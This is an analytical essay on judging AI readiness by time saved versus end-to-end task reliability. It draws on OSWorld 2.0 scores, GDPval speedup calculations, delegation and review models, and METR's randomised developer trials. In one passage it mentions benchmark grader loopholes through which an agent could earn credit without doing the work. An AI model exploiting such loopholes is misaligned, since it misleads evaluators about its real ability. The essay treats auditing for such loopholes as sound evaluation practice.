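# Time savings versus end-to-end reliability as measures of AI readiness

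## Time saved and work finished unaided: the two measures

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems can now take on office tasks that take a person an hour or more, such as filing an expense claim or repairing a presentation. Two measures are used to judge a system's readiness for such work. *Time saving* is the percentage by which using AI reduces the human working time on a task. *End-to-end reliability* is the probability that the system finishes a whole task to an acceptable standard without human help. The two can diverge widely, because a person may save time with a system that often fails, even after checking and repairing its output. The question is what a good score on one measure alone implies for handing work over and checking it afterwards.

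### Speed and completion on OSWorld 2.0

An AI agent is a language model plus a scaffold, the software that gives the model tools and runs it in a loop. The model receives an instruction, takes an action such as a click or a short program, receives the result, and acts again until the task is over. *OSWorld 2.0* (XLANG Lab, 2026) tests agents on 108 computer tasks, and the median task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours. To file an expense claim in one task, the agent has to follow the employer's guidelines, find the right amount among messy receipts, trace the order through email and bank records, react to a new email that arrives partway through, and ask the user about an inconsistency before it submits the form.

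OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the new model scored 72.6% on this test at roughly 40 minutes per task, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% at roughly 75 minutes. These results do not establish that the new model saves its users almost half their time, or that it finishes nearly three in four tasks.

The minutes come from latency simulations of the agent's running time; no person was timed. The percentages are average partial credit, not success rates. OpenAI's results table labels them as partial scores on an offline set, meaning the tasks that work without internet access. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI benchmarks, explains that OSWorld 2.0's partial score is the average fraction of checkpoints an agent satisfies per task, while binary accuracy is the percentage of tasks on which it passes every checkpoint. With about 27 checkpoints per task,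 the two scores can differ widely. An agent that met 26 of 27 equally weighted checkpoints on every task would have a partial score of 96% and a binary accuracy of zero.

XLANG Lab gave partial credit because pass/fail scoring is too coarse to track progress on long tasks. It gives zero both to an agent that gets nowhere and to one that does most of the work but misses a last verification step. But for someone who wants to send off the expense claim without reading it, only the pass/fail figure is useful, and OpenAI's announcement does not include it for GPT-6 Astra.

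*RSIAgent* (Zhu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) reports both partial and binary results for OSWorld 2.0 and for Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work on a computer. *BlenderWorld* (2026), a test of building 3D scenes from references, reports both kinds of result for GPT-6 Astra.

| Test | System | Average score | Tasks fully correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld 2.0, offline tasks | GPT-5.6 Sol | 64.1% | 28.1% |
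| OSWorld 2.0, offline tasks | Claude Opus 5 | 70.2% | 34.7% |
| OSWorld 2.0, offline tasks | GPT-6 Astra | 72.6% | not reported |
| Agents' Last Exam, near-term tasks | GPT-5.6 Sol | 78.8% | 47.8% |
| Agents' Last Exam, near-term tasks | GPT-6 Astra | 82.3% | 52.2% |
| BlenderWorld | GPT-6 Astra | 79.9% | 42.2% |

Zhu and colleagues copied most of their comparison figures from developers' reports and leaderboards, so test conditions may differ between rows. Those differences could shift a figure by a few points but could hardly produce a gap of thirty or more. On OSWorld 2.0, Claude Opus 5 and Zhu and colleagues' own agent, before it had practised in the environment, scored close to GPT-6 Astra and each completed a little over a third of the tasks. The agent completed 37.8%, with an average score of 72.0%. GPT-6 Astra probably also left more than half of the tasks unfinished, though this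 is a guess based on the results of those two systems. In early December 2026, the best entry on the public leaderboard, Snorkel AI's *OSWorld 2.0*, was a run of Claude Opus 5 that completed 44.3% of tasks, with a partial score of 77.7%.

The gap widens on longer tasks. Among the models that XLANG Lab plotted at the test's release in June 2026, binary accuracy fell to zero on tasks that take a person more than 163 minutes, while partial scores stayed high.

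### What each measure counts

For time saving, the clock runs on a person. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, counts worker time from receiving the task to handing over the deliverable, so the total includes instructing the AI, waiting for it, checking its draft and repairing it. If T_A is the time with AI and T_B the time without, the saving is

τ = 1 − E[T_A] / E[T_B],

where E stands for the average over tasks and workers. The averaging comes before the division, which gives long tasks more weight than short ones. A saving of 30% then means what a manager would take it to mean, that 30% of the hours are gone.

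The formula is hard to apply because no worker can do the same task for the first time twice. The usual remedy is a randomised controlled trial (RCT), which assigns people or tasks to AI or no AI by chance. The two groups then differ systematically only in the use of AI, so researchers can attribute the difference in average time to it. However, this gives them only an average saving. As Lijo points out, when workers do each task only once, the data cannot show how much time the AI saved on any particular task.

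τ also doesn't measure the quality of the work. Lijo imagines two analysts with the same AI draft of a one-page brief that takes 90 minutes to write by hand. One checks the draft against the companies' filings, corrects two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other only reads it and finishes in six. The second analyst saves more time, 93% compared with 62%, but leaves both errors in the brief.

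For this reason Lijo reports τ together with δ, the share of deliverables that contain a defect when workers use AI minus the share when they do not. An independent auditor inspects both sets after hand-over without knowing which is which. Any defect the auditor finds in the AI-assisted set is an *escaped error*, a mistake in AI output that review missed or that nobody looked for. δ is a difference because people also make mistakes without AI, and it is negative when the AI-assisted set has the smaller share of defects. Together, τ and δ determine how long a defect can take to fix before the tool stops saving time overall. If AI saves 18 minutes per task and lets through three extra defective deliverables per hundred, it saves time overall only when fixing a defect later takes less than 18/0.03 = 600 minutes.

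To measure end-to-end reliability, an evaluator sets a task and a standard, lets the system work unaided, and counts the attempts that meet the standard. This requires no comparison group and no timing of people. Time matters only as a limit, if at all; XLANG Lab stopped its agents after 500 steps. The hard part is getting the standard right. XLANG Lab audited its graders for loopholes that would let an agent earn credit without doing the work, and for rigid checks that would reject acceptable solutions. Either kind of mistake changes the measured reliability even though the agent has not changed.

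*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) uses "reliability" more narrowly, to mean consistency across repeated runs, robustness to changed conditions, predictability of failure and limited harm, all separate from the success rate. The distinction matters even when the word is used more broadly. An agent that always fails on the same few tasks can have the same success rate as one that fails at random, but it is much easier to work with because its failures are predictable.

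The two measures differ most in whether someone can correct the system's failures. In a study of time saving, the worker can, so each failure either adds minutes of checking, repairing or redoing, or goes uncaught. In an end-to-end test, nobody steps in to correct failures.

### Human time, running time and task length

In reports on AI, a figure in minutes can mean several things. *Human working time* is the time a person spends on the task, with or without AI. *Running time* is how long the agent takes. The *human-equivalent length* of a task is how long a person needs to do it without AI, and it measures the size of the task, whoever does it.

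Papers state a change in any of these as either the percentage of time saved or the *speedup factor*, which is the old time divided by the new. A saving of s corresponds to a factor of 1/(1 − s). OpenAI's 40 minutes, compared with 75, is 47% less running time, or a factor of 1.9. Large factors can mislead. Moving from a 90% saving to a 95% saving doubles the factor from 10 to 20 but saves only five more minutes on a 100-minute task.

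All three kinds of time appear in *GDPval* (Patwardhan et al., 2025), OpenAI's test of professional tasks. According to Lijo, the tasks took an expert 404 minutes on average, GPT-5 produced a draft in about 4.5 minutes, and an expert took 109 minutes to review a draft. OpenAI's announcement described frontier models as roughly 100 times faster than experts, which compares running time with human-equivalent length. *GDPval* estimates that GPT-5 speeds up the work by a factor of only 1.12 to 1.39, saving 11% to 28% of the time, when an expert reviews each draft and redoes the task if the draft is not good enough. GPT-5 is more than a year old and its successors do better work, but the mismatch between the two comparisons does not depend on the model's age.

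An agent's running time can fall considerably with little change in how much it completes. XLANG Lab ran Claude Opus 4.8 with one action per step and then with several actions bundled into each step. Bundling cut the average number of steps per task from 190 to 103, while the completion rate rose from 18.5% to 20.6%. For this reason, some tests measure efficiency separately. *OSWorld-Human* (2025) recorded how people carried out the 369 tasks of the original OSWorld and compared agents' actions with theirs. The best agent succeeded on 42.5% of tasks but scored only 17.4% on the strictest measure of efficiency.

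Whether a faster agent saves human time depends on what the person does while it runs. Someone who watches the agent work saves the full 35-minute difference between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. A person who turns to other work saves almost none of it, because they spend their own time only on writing the request and reviewing the result.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, uses human-equivalent length to define an agent's *time horizon*, the length of task at which METR predicts that the agent will succeed at a stated rate, such as 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the horizon describes the difficulty of the task, and that agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. Readers often mistake a two-hour horizon to mean that the agent can work alone for two hours.

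### Who checks the work

The relevant measure depends on how a person uses the system. In *assisted work*, the person does the task with the AI's help on parts of it, as when a programmer accepts one suggestion and rewrites the next. End-to-end reliability is not relevant here because the AI never delivers a complete piece of work. The decision to use it depends on how much time it saves, along with the quality of the resulting work.

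*Reviewed delegation* gives the whole task to the system and has a person check the result before anyone uses it. Patwardhan and colleagues modelled this with an expert who asks for a draft, reviews it, asks again if it is unsatisfactory, and finally does the task personally if no draft will do. Both measures matter here. Reliability determines how often the expert has to do the task, the length of the review determines how much of the expert's time each attempt takes, and a short formula relates these two factors to the time saved.

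Under *unattended delegation*, a person hands over the task and uses the result without checking it. The time saving is then close to 100% whatever the quality of the output, because the person spends almost no time on the task. Whether the arrangement is a good one therefore has to be judged by end-to-end reliability, weighed against the harm a failure would cause.

Rabanser and colleagues similarly distinguish augmentation, in which a human reviewer acts as a "reliability backstop", from automation, in which the agent's output is the final action. They credit this backstop for the wide adoption of coding assistants that are far from perfect. In their view, an agent that succeeds on 90% of its tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but unacceptable without a reviewer.

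It is therefore risky to infer either measure from the other. METR (2026) warns that a 50% time horizon of some number of hours does not mean that people can delegate every shorter task, since work that is hard to verify and where mistakes have serious consequences may need a success rate of 98% or more before automating it is worthwhile. The horizon also does not translate directly into a speedup. METR notes that estimating the speedup requires knowing how long people spend prompting, waiting, checking output and writing things by hand, which takes data such as usage logs or screen recordings. An office that halves its hours by using reviewed drafts has learned that its reviewers and the system work well together, but it cannot tell from the hours alone how often the system fails. The same saving could come from a system that seldom fails or from one that fails often in ways a reviewer spots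 immediately.

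## How reliability turns into time saved

Suppose a task takes a person T minutes by hand. With AI, the person spends d minutes giving instructions and r minutes reviewing the output, which is acceptable with probability q. If the output is not acceptable, the person discards it and does the task by hand. The expected human time is then

d + r + (1 − q)T.

The person pays for instructions and review every time, and for the full task only when the system fails. As a share of T, the time saving is

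q − (d + r)/T,

so AI saves time whenever q exceeds (d + r)/T. That can be a very low bar. When instructions and review together take six minutes on a one-hour task, a system that succeeds on one attempt in nine already saves a little time.

If that system succeeds six times in ten, the expected time is 6 + 0.4 × 60 = 30 minutes. The system halves the work even though four outputs in ten are useless. But if someone chains ten such tasks, each building on the last, without checking any outputs along the way, the chance that all ten succeed is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%, assuming failures are independent.

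A second system might succeed 99% of the time on work that is slow to check, perhaps because the reviewer has to trace every figure to its source. Instructions take three minutes and review takes 36. The expected time is 39.6 minutes, a saving of only about a third, but an unattended chain of ten tasks succeeds about 90% of the time. A manager would choose the first system to save hours but the second to leave work running overnight.

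Improvements in reliability also affect the two measures differently. In reviewed work, each percentage point of reliability adds one percentage point of time saved, whatever the starting level. In an unattended chain of tasks, the last few points matter most. Going from 99% to 99.9% saves less than one additional percentage point of time in reviewed work, but it raises the chance of completing 100 tasks in a row from 37% to 90%.

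### GDPval's speedup calculation

*GDPval* used this formula in 2025 with some substitutions. It replaced instruction time with the model's running time, which assumes the expert waits while the model works. It put review at 109 minutes, based on how long graders spent when they first judged a task, and doing the task by hand at 404 minutes. For q it used the model's win rate, the share of comparisons in which graders preferred the model's deliverable to a human expert's. With these inputs, a model has to win about 28% of the time to break even.

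| Model | Win rate | Speedup factor, one attempt | Speedup factor, repeated attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 0.87 | 0.46 |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| o3 | 35.2% | 1.08 | 1.28 |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 1.12 | 1.39 |

A factor below 1 is a slowdown. An expert who tried GPT-4o once on every task would have lost time, because they would have reviewed and then discarded seven of every eight drafts.

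In the last column, the expert keeps asking for new drafts until one is good enough. That takes 1/q attempts on average, so the expected time is (d + r)/q. This is less than T when q exceeds (d + r)/T, the same condition as before. Retrying therefore magnifies the time saved or lost on a single attempt, which is why it improves the result for GPT-5 and makes it much worse for GPT-4o.

The win rate is a strict standard for q, since a draft can lose to an expert's work and still be usable. OpenAI asked other experts to rate a set of GPT-5 deliverables that had lost. The most common verdict was "acceptable but subpar", and only about 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic". If the expert had to redo only that 29% of losing drafts, the failure rate would fall from 61% to about 18% and the speedup from a single attempt would rise from 1.12 to about 2.2. This rough estimate suggests that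 the choice of standard matters as much as the choice of model.

Lijo expresses the same uncertainty as a range. If fixing a failed draft takes anywhere from no time to as long as redoing the whole task, GPT-5's single-attempt speedup lies between 1.12 and 3.56. The upper limit doesn't depend on draft quality. Review alone takes 27% of the time needed to do the task, so even a model that always succeeded and answered instantly could not give a speedup above about 3.7 unless review became faster.

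Newer models have come closer to that limit. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025) reports that GPT-5.2 won or tied 70.9% of comparisons, against 38.8% for GPT-5, and OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) reports 84.9% for GPT-5.5. The conference version of *GDPval* kept the original speedup table, so these models have no official figures for review and redoing. With their scores, the single-attempt formula gives speedup factors of about 1.8 for GPT-5.2 and 2.4 for GPT-5.5, if review still takes 109 minutes and running time is left out. By this estimate, GPT-5.5 saves a little under 60% of the expert's time, and most of the remaining time is spent on review.

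### When skipping review pays

So far, review has caught every failure. Suppose instead that it catches a share s of errors, that a caught error costs T as before, and that an escaped error costs L, counted in the time people later spend dealing with it. Review then costs r on every output and saves s(L − T) on each faulty one. Skipping it pays only when

q > 1 − r/(s(L − T)).

If a one-hour task has a ten-minute review that catches 80% of errors, and each undetected error wastes 100 hours, the reliability threshold for skipping review is 1 − 10/(0.8 × (6,000 − 60)), or about 99.8%. A system that is 99% reliable is well below this. Without review, its errors waste an average of 60 minutes per task, as long as doing the task by hand takes. With review, the total is about 22 minutes, excluding time for instructions.

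Imperfect review also raises the reliability the system needs before it saves time. If review caught every error, the system would save time once q passed 17%. With a fifth of the errors escaping at 100 hours each, q has to pass 96%, assuming the person makes no mistakes when working by hand. If people get one task in a hundred wrong and nobody notices, the threshold drops to about 91.5%. Even so, reviewed delegation makes sense over a much narrower range than the simple formula suggests. Assuming no human mistakes, the person should do the task if q is below 96%, and above 99.8% review takes more time than it saves.

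*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who chooses among manual work, delegation with checking and delegation without it. In the model, for any given amount of checking, the worker's payoff is linear in the share of work delegated, so the best choice is to delegate everything or nothing. Two workers who differ only slightly in their ability to catch errors may therefore work in entirely different ways.

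Their model also separates the worker's losses from the organisation's. Suppose the organisation loses 100 hours to an escaped error, but only five of them fall on the worker who let it through. By the threshold formula, that worker gains from skipping review once the system is about 95% reliable. At 97% reliability, skipping review saves the worker about four minutes per task but loses the organisation more than two hours. Huang and colleagues show that workers can over-delegate in this way without bias or misplaced trust, simply by responding sensibly to the losses they personally bear.

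Factories have long had a similar rule. Baudin (2017) describes the version that the statistician W. Edwards Deming published in 1986. It divides the cost of inspecting one piece by the cost of accepting a defective one. The factory should inspect every piece if the share of defective pieces is above that ratio, and no pieces if it is below. SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* lists conditions for the rule, including that the factory tests the final product before it leaves, so a bad part always comes to light. A lot of office work has no such test. A wrong figure in a report may surface a year later or never, and L is then largely a guess.

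Lijo tested whether an AI reviewer would follow such a rule when checking short financial briefs. The prompt counted each lookup as three minutes and each missed error as ten hours, so checking all nine lines of a brief saved time on average when more than 4.5% of drafts were wrong. When told that the error rate was 2%, the reviewer checked nothing in three out of four reviews. At 10% and above, it checked every line every time. It almost never checked only part of a brief, even though a single lookup would have caught about a third of the errors. The test covered one model, and its prompt stated the time figures, which people rarely have written down.

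They rarely know q either. Lijo calculates that, to be 95% confident that the error rate is below some threshold, an auditor needs a run of correct outputs whose length is about three divided by that threshold. For the 0.2% in the example, the auditor needs about 1,400 outputs of the same kind without an error. If the auditor also misses a fifth of errors, the run must be closer to 1,800. An office that does this task ten times a week would need almost three years to collect even 1,400.

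### Bottlenecks and weak links

A task is usually only part of a job, and a saving on the task shrinks accordingly. If AI makes a share p of the job k times faster, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

1/((1 − p) + p/k).

If AI halves the time spent on 30% of a job, the whole job speeds up by a factor of 1/0.85, or about 1.18. If AI did that 30% instantly, the factor would still be only 1.43, because the other 70% would take as long as before. Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law, and Lijo's limit on GPT-5's speedup is the same law applied to review. The 60%-reliable system from the start of this section halves the time on its tasks, so it would save six hours of a 40-hour week if those tasks took up 30% of the week.

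This treats the parts of a job as separate, so that doing one badly has no effect on the rest. The economist Michael Kremer's 1993 O-ring model, named after the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*, instead multiplies the qualities of the steps, so one worthless step makes the whole product worthless even if every other step is perfect. *Artificial Intelligence and work* (2022) quotes the labour economist David Autor as saying that, as a result, when machines make some steps more reliable or cheaper, the remaining human steps become more valuable.

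If quality means the chance of getting a step right, the value of improving one step depends on all the others. Suppose a job has ten steps and an engineer raises the reliability of one from 60% to 99%. If the other nine are also at 60%, the chance of an unattended success rises by less than half a percentage point. If they are at 99%, it rises by about 36 points. When a person reviews each step separately and redoes it if necessary, the same improvement saves 39% of the time for that step in both cases. A firm can therefore record steady time savings for years while its chance of completing the whole process unattended stays close to zero, then rises quickly as the last weak steps improve.

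Review can also cover several steps at once. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) argues that the benefit of automating a step depends on whether neighbouring steps can join the same block of AI work, and that the benefits come only when AI quality passes a threshold that makes longer blocks worthwhile. The formula from the start of the section suggests where such a threshold might lie. If a job has ten one-hour steps, instructing and reviewing each separately takes six minutes per step. Giving one set of instructions and doing one review at the end takes six minutes in total, but any mistake means redoing all ten hours of work.

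| Reliability of each step | Human time, ten reviews | Human time, one review |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 5 hours | 10 hours |
| 99% | 66 minutes | 63 minutes |
| 99.9% | 61 minutes | 12 minutes |

At 60%, the single review saves no time. The two arrangements break even just below 99%, and by 99.9% the single review takes only a fifth of the time. The break-even point depends on the optimistic assumption that reviewing the finished product is as quick as reviewing one step. It would be higher if the final review were slower, and lower if the reviewer could find the faulty step and redo only the work after it.

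The O-ring model also makes time savings harder to interpret. In *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026), a worker has a fixed amount of time. When a machine takes over one task, the worker spends the freed time on the remaining tasks and does them better. A time sheet would then show no saving, even though the product had improved. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that measures which add up the automation risk of individual tasks will overstate how many workers AI displaces when tasks depend on one another.

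Not every job is an O-ring job, though. A support agent who handles 50 separate enquiries and gets one wrong has still handled 49 properly. For work like that, adding up the time saved on each task is much more accurate than multiplying the chances of success.

### Relaxing the assumptions

The 0.6% chance of completing ten tasks in a row assumes that failures are independent. If they all had a common cause, such as a missing password, the ten tasks would succeed or fail together and the chain would work 60% of the time. The average saving from reviewing the tasks one by one would stay at 50%, because the average does not depend on whether failures are correlated. The saving would rise to 54% if the person knew in advance which 40% of tasks would fail, because they could do those by hand without asking for a draft.

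The estimate for repeated attempts depends more heavily on the attempts being independent. *GDPval*'s factor of 1.39 for GPT-5 rests on the assumption that every new draft has the same chance of winning as the last. If the model always fails on the same tasks, a second draft only adds another review, and the best available factor is the 1.12 from a single attempt. *GDPval* also points out that an expert who has seen one bad draft can improve the instructions and will probably review the next draft faster, which would raise the factor.

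Failures can also be concentrated in long tasks, as they were in *GDPval*, where win rates were highest on tasks under two hours and declined steadily with length. An average success rate then overstates the time saved. Suppose a system succeeds on 90% of one-hour tasks and 30% of nine-hour tasks, in equal numbers, and that instructions and review take 10% of the time a person would need to do each task. Its average success rate is 60%, which suggests a saving of 50%. The true saving is 26%, because most of the failures are on the tasks that take longest to redo.

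Assuming that a failed draft is worthless usually understates the time saved. If repairing one takes a fraction f of the full task time, the expected human time becomes d + r + (1 − q)fT. Suppose a repair takes 15 minutes (f = 0.25) on the one-hour task with six minutes of instructions and review. The 60%-reliable system now saves 80% of the time instead of 50%. Even a system with zero end-to-end reliability would save 65%, since six minutes plus a 15-minute repair is 21 minutes.

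This is probably the main reason the two measures diverge in practice, and why partial scores like those on OSWorld 2.0 are somewhat useful to anyone who plans to repair the output. But f can also be greater than 1, for example when a person spends half an hour trying to understand a broken draft before giving up and starting again. AI can then slow the work down even when it succeeds fairly often.

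Finally, the agent's running time reduces the time saved only if someone waits for it. The wait hardly matters for drafts as quick as GPT-5's, but OpenAI described GPT-5.2 as more than 11 times as fast as an expert, which could still mean more than half an hour on a 404-minute task. An expert who waited 37 minutes for each draft would have a speedup of about 1.5 instead of 1.8. One who worked on something else meanwhile, or ran several agents at once, would keep the 1.8 speedup, apart from the time needed to refocus on the task.

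Running more agents does not reduce the human time per task. With the 60%-reliable system, each one-hour task still needs 30 minutes of a person's time, so one person can handle at most two tasks an hour. The person spends 24 of those 30 minutes redoing failed work, time that better reliability would free. With the 99%-reliable system, the person spends 36 of the 39.6 minutes on review, and greater reliability helps only if it allows them to check less.

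## Randomised trials of working time with and without AI

The formulas above require a success rate and a review time, which few offices know. A randomised trial can estimate the time saved without either figure, because it compares total working time with and without AI, including time spent on prompting, checking, repairs and abandoned attempts.

### METR's early-2025 trial

In most early trials of AI coding tools, programmers did set exercises. METR instead timed 16 experienced open-source developers on their own work, as reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). The developers had contributed to their projects for an average of five years. The projects were about ten years old, averaged more than 1.1 million lines of code and had strict standards for accepting changes.

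Each developer listed real tasks, such as fixing a reported bug, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. METR asked for tasks of two hours at most. A simulated coin flip then determined whether the developer could use AI on each task. This produced 136 tasks with AI and 110 without. On the AI tasks, developers could use any tool they liked, or none. Most worked in Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, and used Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, then among the strongest models.

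The developers reported their own working time, including time spent after they submitted a change, when another member of the project usually reviewed it and the developer made the requested corrections. Lijo distinguishes a "stopwatch view" of time saved, which is whatever a clock records, from a "ledger view", which compares two whole workflows, each run until someone uses the output. METR's measure is close to the ledger view because it includes the time developers spend fixing a careless draft after review, but it leaves out the reviewer's time and any bugs that surface months later.

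Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. That is a time saving of −19%, or a speedup factor of 0.84. The raw averages differed by 34%, but the tasks randomly assigned to AI happened to be slightly harder by the developers' own forecasts, and the 19% figure corrects for this.

### Believed and measured savings

Before the work, the developers forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. On a task that takes 100 minutes by hand, they thought they had spent 80 minutes with AI when they had spent 119. METR also asked outside experts to predict the result. On average, the 34 economists expected savings of 39% and the 54 machine-learning researchers expected 38%.

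The developers' forecasts for individual tasks had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, both with AI and without it. They could tell long tasks from short ones, but they were wrong about whether AI would speed up or slow down their work.

This makes it hard to interpret surveys in which people estimate their own savings. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026), a study of one company, cites research on early code-completion tools in which developers liked the tools although the measured effects were modest or absent. In May 2026, METR published a survey of 349 technical workers, whose median estimate was that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.4 to 2. METR advises scepticism about the size of that figure. Its trial can't be used to correct the estimates, though, because the error of 39 percentage points comes from 16 people who used tools that are now obsolete.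 Other workers may misjudge by less, or in the other direction.

### Why the tasks took longer

METR's researchers labelled what developers were doing in 143 hours of screen recordings, at intervals of about ten seconds. With AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share prompting, waiting for output and reading it. Their screens were also idle somewhat more often. Reviewing and cleaning up AI output took about 9% of the time, and waiting took about 4%. If those shares hold for the average task, they account for roughly 15 of the 119 minutes. The 19-minute slowdown is net of any time AI saved on coding, so review and waiting cannot explain all of it.

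Becker and colleagues examined 20 possible explanations. They found evidence for five, evidence against six, and no clear evidence either way on the other nine. They warn that most of this evidence comes from small subsets of the data and is only suggestive.

Unreliable output is one of the five factors. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and they often read, tested or edited a suggestion before rejecting it. Three-quarters of the developers said they read every line of the code they accepted, and 56% said they often had to make major changes to it. One spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI, then discarded the result and solved it by hand.

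Three more explanations concern the setting: the developers already knew their code very well, the projects were large and complex, and much of the important context was undocumented. One developer explained that the model lacked information about the strange old data the code still had to handle, so it could not identify which line had to stay. The slowdown was greater on tasks where developers rated themselves as experts, while they reported large gains on unfamiliar tasks. One who had never used Git hooks, scripts that run automatically at set points in a programmer's work, thought the task would have taken three more hours without AI. The trial therefore measured the effect of AI on people working where they were strongest, and its result is compatible with large savings for someone new to a codebase.

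The remaining explanation for the slowdown is that the developers were too optimistic about AI. Using it was optional, so they could have avoided nearly all of the loss by stopping if they had known it was slowing them down, but they kept using it because they thought it was helping.

Some of the unclear explanations would change what the 19% means. Developers might have done more work on the AI tasks, for example by adding features they would otherwise have skipped. They wrote 47% more code per forecast hour on those tasks, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Developers who said their AI tasks had grown in scope were also slowed down less than the others, whereas this explanation predicts they would be slowed down more. Developers might also have accepted slower work because it was less tiring, and some said that working with AI took less effort.

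The evidence was against several simpler explanations for the slowdown. Developers used AI on a task where it was forbidden in only three of the 54 recordings METR checked. An unfamiliar editor was not the cause, since developers who used similar editors with and without AI still took 24% longer when AI was allowed. Developers also showed no clear improvement over their first 30 to 50 hours with Cursor.

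The result is much less certain for other developers than the interval suggests. The range from 2% to 39% allows for chance variation within this trial. A reanalysis, *modelling variation in the metr uplift study*, estimates what other trials might find if the effect of AI varies between settings as much as effects do in medical and economic trials. On that assumption, a repeat could find that AI changes working time by between 55% less and 193% more, and the probability that AI slows people down on average is between 66% and 79%. The assumption comes from other fields, but it helps explain how the tools that slowed these 16 developers down could make others much faster.

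### The late-2025 follow-up

METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025. By then, many developers had moved to agents such as Claude Code and Codex, which can work through a task with little supervision. Ten of the original developers returned and 47 new ones joined. They worked on more than 800 tasks in 143 code repositories, some smaller and newer than those in the first trial.

The returning developers took 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new developers took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, so neither result rules out a small slowdown. Still, the estimate for the returning developers changed a lot in less than a year, from 119 minutes with AI to 82 on a task that takes 100 minutes without it.

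METR nevertheless considers the new data an unreliable guide to the effect of AI, mainly because of who took part and which tasks they submitted. More developers than before declined to join because they did not want to do half of their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably led more developers to decline. Among participants, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided any task that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it.

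Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take two hours by hand. AI cuts five of them to half an hour and makes no difference to the rest, so the true saving is 37.5%. If the developer keeps four of the five tasks on which AI helps out of the trial, a trial of the remaining six will show a saving of 12.5%. Tasks are still assigned at random, and the estimate is correct for the tasks in the trial, but those tasks no longer represent the developer's work.

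The first trial had a milder form of this problem. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant describes holding back tasks that seemed too important or daunting to do without AI, and large, open-ended tasks that were hard to define in advance.

Some developers in the second trial also failed to finish tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI, and one finished none of them. If these were the longest tasks, the trial would underestimate the average time without AI, and therefore the time AI saves. METR timed one task at a time, but developers who used an agent often worked on something unrelated while it ran, and some ran several agents at once. Both groups found it hard to say how much of their time belonged to each task.

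METR concludes that its figures probably understate the saving and are only very weak evidence of its size. The claim that they understate it assumes developers know which tasks AI speeds up. The first trial gives some reason to doubt this, since developers there completely misjudged AI's effect. If developers withhold tasks because they wrongly expect AI to speed them up, the withheld tasks may not differ much from the rest.

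A reanalysis of the data, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), offers a partial check. It estimates a time saving of 6% across all developers. The saving was 12% on tasks where a developer had forecast that AI would save at least an hour, and 5% on the others. The forecasts therefore contained some information, though much less than the developers' enthusiasm would suggest. Savings also varied between developers, and the largest was about 25%.

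TFD then roughly adjusts for the missing data by assuming that half of all tasks and developers were missing and that these resembled the most favourable cases in the sample, which gives an overall saving of about 20%. TFD chose the one-hour cut-off partly because it produced a larger contrast, and describes the whole calculation as deliberately generous. Even so, 20% is not an upper limit, because a sample without any 20-hour tasks that AI can finish in two hours cannot show how much time developers save on such tasks.

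People also choose different work once they have AI, so the time saved depends on which tasks are counted. *Task Substitution and Uplift*, a May 2026 note from METR, distinguishes the effect of AI on old tasks, on new tasks and on the value of the work, and shows that the three can differ a great deal. For example, a developer might fix four bugs in an eight-hour day. AI cuts the time per bug from 120 minutes to 96, and the time for a prototype from eight hours to one. If a prototype is worth as much as one bug fix, the developer will switch to prototypes and produce eight units of value a day instead of four. This doubling in value could not be predicted from either the 1.25-fold speedup on bugs or the eightfold speedup on prototypes.

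### Comparing two models

METR listed several ways to repair the design. One was to run shorter trials with higher pay, which would make it easier to persuade people to work without AI. Another was to assign whole developers, instead of individual tasks, to AI or no AI. This would remove much of the incentive to withhold particular tasks, but it would deter even more people from taking part, since some would have to give up AI for every task. It would also need a larger sample for the same precision.

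METR's later pilot, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (November 2026), gave all participants AI and the same task and varied only the model, randomly assigning them to Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Participants had eight hours of active human time to make a script for fine-tuning an AI model run as fast as possible. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speedup factor of 1.8, or 45% less human time.

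In this design, participants never have to work without AI and cannot withhold tasks. It also sets a quality standard, because it compares the times taken to reach the same script speed. However, it measures only the advantage of one model over another. It cannot show how long the task would take without AI, so the factor of 1.8 is not comparable with METR's earlier percentages. The factor also comes from a single optimisation task with a numerical score, where people and agents can see at once whether a change has helped, which is not possible in a lot of professional work.

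### Other trials of speed and output

The first trials of AI coding tools found large time savings, but they tested much weaker systems on simpler work. In 2023, Peng and colleagues asked developers to write a basic web server in JavaScript. Those with GitHub Copilot, which at the time mainly suggested code as the programmer typed, took 56% less time. Becker and colleagues point out that the developers could see the automatic tests their program had to pass, and that the AI's training data probably contained many similar programs. In 2024, Paradis and colleagues also used a set task in a trial at Google and found a time saving of 21%.

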